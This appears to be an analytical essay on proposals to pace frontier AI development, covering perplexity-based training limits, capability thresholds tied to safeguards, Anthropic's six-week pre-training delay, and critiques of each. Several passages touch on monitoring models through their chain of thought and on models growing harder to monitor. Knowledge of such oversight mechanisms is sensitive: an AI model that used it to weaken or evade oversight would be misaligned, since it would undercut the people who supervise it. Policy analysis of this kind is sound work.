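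On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using this measure to set shared limits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he linked the company's scores to the abilities that appeared at each level. The table converts the scores to perplexity, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
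| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, which he can't yet specify |

Pachocki wants developers to commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI systems reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to the current method of monitoring a reasoning model by reading its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. Industry would then set the next limit, so the limit would move when safety research succeeds, regardless of what rivals have trained. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set neither a first limit nor a date.

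A perplexity limit has an advantage over a limit on raw compute when algorithms are improving quickly. Pachocki thinks AI systems could produce an avalanche of advances in pre-training as soon as 2027. A perplexity limit would still hold back a developer that used those advances, but a compute ceiling would not. For this reason, a METR employee quoted by Zvi, writing in a personal capacity, considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute alone. A developer can also measure perplexity during a run and stop at the limit, though it can't predict the final score as exactly as it can a FLOP total.

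The first of four difficulties that Pachocki himself named is that labs use different evaluation texts and train on different mixtures of data. Mint's *Explained* adds that perplexity is useful for comparing models only if they read the same text, split into tokens in the same way. OpenAI measured its scores on a snapshot of the company's code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, so another lab can learn little from OpenAI's 0.76 about how its own models compare. A developer could obey a shared limit without knowing its rivals' scores, but all developers would need a common test.

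Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task people care about. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand that particular abilities would appear at particular scores. A limit of 0.70 would therefore be a guess about where the danger starts, like a fixed FLOP threshold.

The measure also does not capture progress after pre-training. Reasoning greatly improves what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Since OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed almost all of the company's progress over the next three years, except GPT-4.5.

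The last difficulty is that nobody knows the lowest score a model can achieve, because some of the text is inherently unpredictable. As models approach that score, Pachocki expects smaller improvements in perplexity to bring larger jumps in ability. Successive limits would therefore have to be set progressively closer together, and nobody can say in advance by how much.

On 2 December the AI Futures Project responded to a simple version of the proposal, in which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity than today's for at least the next few months. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) thought a neutral third party could build a shared test fairly easily. They worried little about the lack of a link to real tasks or the unknown floor, because those problems affect when to slow down, and they think the time is now. They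 were more concerned about progress after pre-training, arguing that existing pre-trained models may already be good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit.

Larsen and colleagues also raise the problem of overhang, meaning progress that builds up unused behind a limit. Researchers would keep finding better pre-training algorithms, and if the limit were lifted or a company broke it, the company could apply them all at once and return to something near the original trend. Thieves could also steal the unused algorithms and speed up other developers. The paper's authors acknowledge that almost every way of slowing AI has a version of this problem. Under a compute-share cap, for instance, a company could suddenly move its chips back to capabilities research. Larsen and colleagues would pair the perplexity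 limit with limits on research into pre-training algorithms.

Perplexity can also be gamed, so someone technically competent would have to examine the training methods and data. Even then, it may be unclear what counts as gaming, since a lab might have ordinary reasons to change its tokens or training objective. Pachocki did not say who would decide. Larsen and colleagues thought other pacing measures would work better, but on balance they still favored the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party adjudicated it, because an imperfect shared standard could be improved later.

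### Limits that depend on safety

Eight days after Pachocki's post, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, widened the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for "evolving limits" on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, which could rise as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. They also proposed requiring developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They would focus the first threshold on whether people can monitor the model, since models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

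The first principle refers to human intelligence, which would change far more slowly than the largest training run. Altman and Brockman consider perplexity, together with other evaluations, the most promising basis for the thresholds, and they call perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ". But perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and they don't explain in their post how to turn a score into a distance from human ability. In a post on X reported in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot.

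OpenAI could tell whether it had reached such a limit without knowing its rivals' training figures, but it is reluctant to be the only company with one. Altman and Brockman complain that they often make major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. They cite the company's September pause in training and evaluating its strongest models, which they say put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

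Amodei published his second essay on pacing the same day. He asked for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, the speed limit on self-improvement, and a rule for pacing the frontier. Under the last, Mynavi News reports, authorities could stop a company from training or deploying a model that had reached a given capability level without matching safety and security. Anthropic's 2023 policy centered on the same idea, but here a government would enforce it on every frontier company. In February, Anthropic justified no longer promising to pause alone by saying that its competitors would carry on. Government enforcement would remove that justification.

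Amodei also acknowledged the conflict that had once led Anthropic to hold Claude back. He wrote that a leading company has more influence over its competitors' safety practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote he added that a company that isn't in the lead can still exert some of that influence, though he did not propose returning to second place.

Lifland would rather cap the compute used for AI research than rely on capability thresholds tied to safeguards, because he thinks contested judgments are unavoidable with the present science of risk assessment. His group, AI Futures Project, had been more optimistic about such judgments as a long-term solution. In August, it suggested that independent assessors might eventually hold each company to a maximum risk, perhaps a 1% chance per month of an existential catastrophe. The group admitted that this limit was enormously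 high. Three companies that each ran that risk for 18 months would together have about a 42% chance of causing a catastrophe.

Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei explains that the company wanted better protection for the model's weights and better alignment, and that no safety incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continued. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. The company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied in January, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI.

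Lifland estimated that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks his model underestimates the effect somewhat. The main reason the effect is so small is probably that the company's other research continued, so the model it trains in January will benefit from two more months of work on algorithms. By this estimate, the 14-day waiting period would have a larger effect than the six-week delay if Anthropic maintained it throughout the period of rapid progress.

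Outsiders can't verify the delay either. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the new run begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The strongest evidence for the delay is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, which told investors that it had delayed pre-training a new model by more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company postponed something. But the filing also shows that the decision was at least five weeks old when Amodei presented it as a step toward his proposed legislation.

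Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, the six-week delay was equivalent to a compute margin of only about 1.2. A margin of 1.5 would put a developer about three months behind, and a margin of 4 about ten months. If those delays translated fully into capability, a lab with a margin of 4 would trail every American competitor and be about level with the Chinese companies. Better techniques would recover some of the distance, but among companies this close together, even a margin of 2 could move a lab from the front of the leading group to the back.
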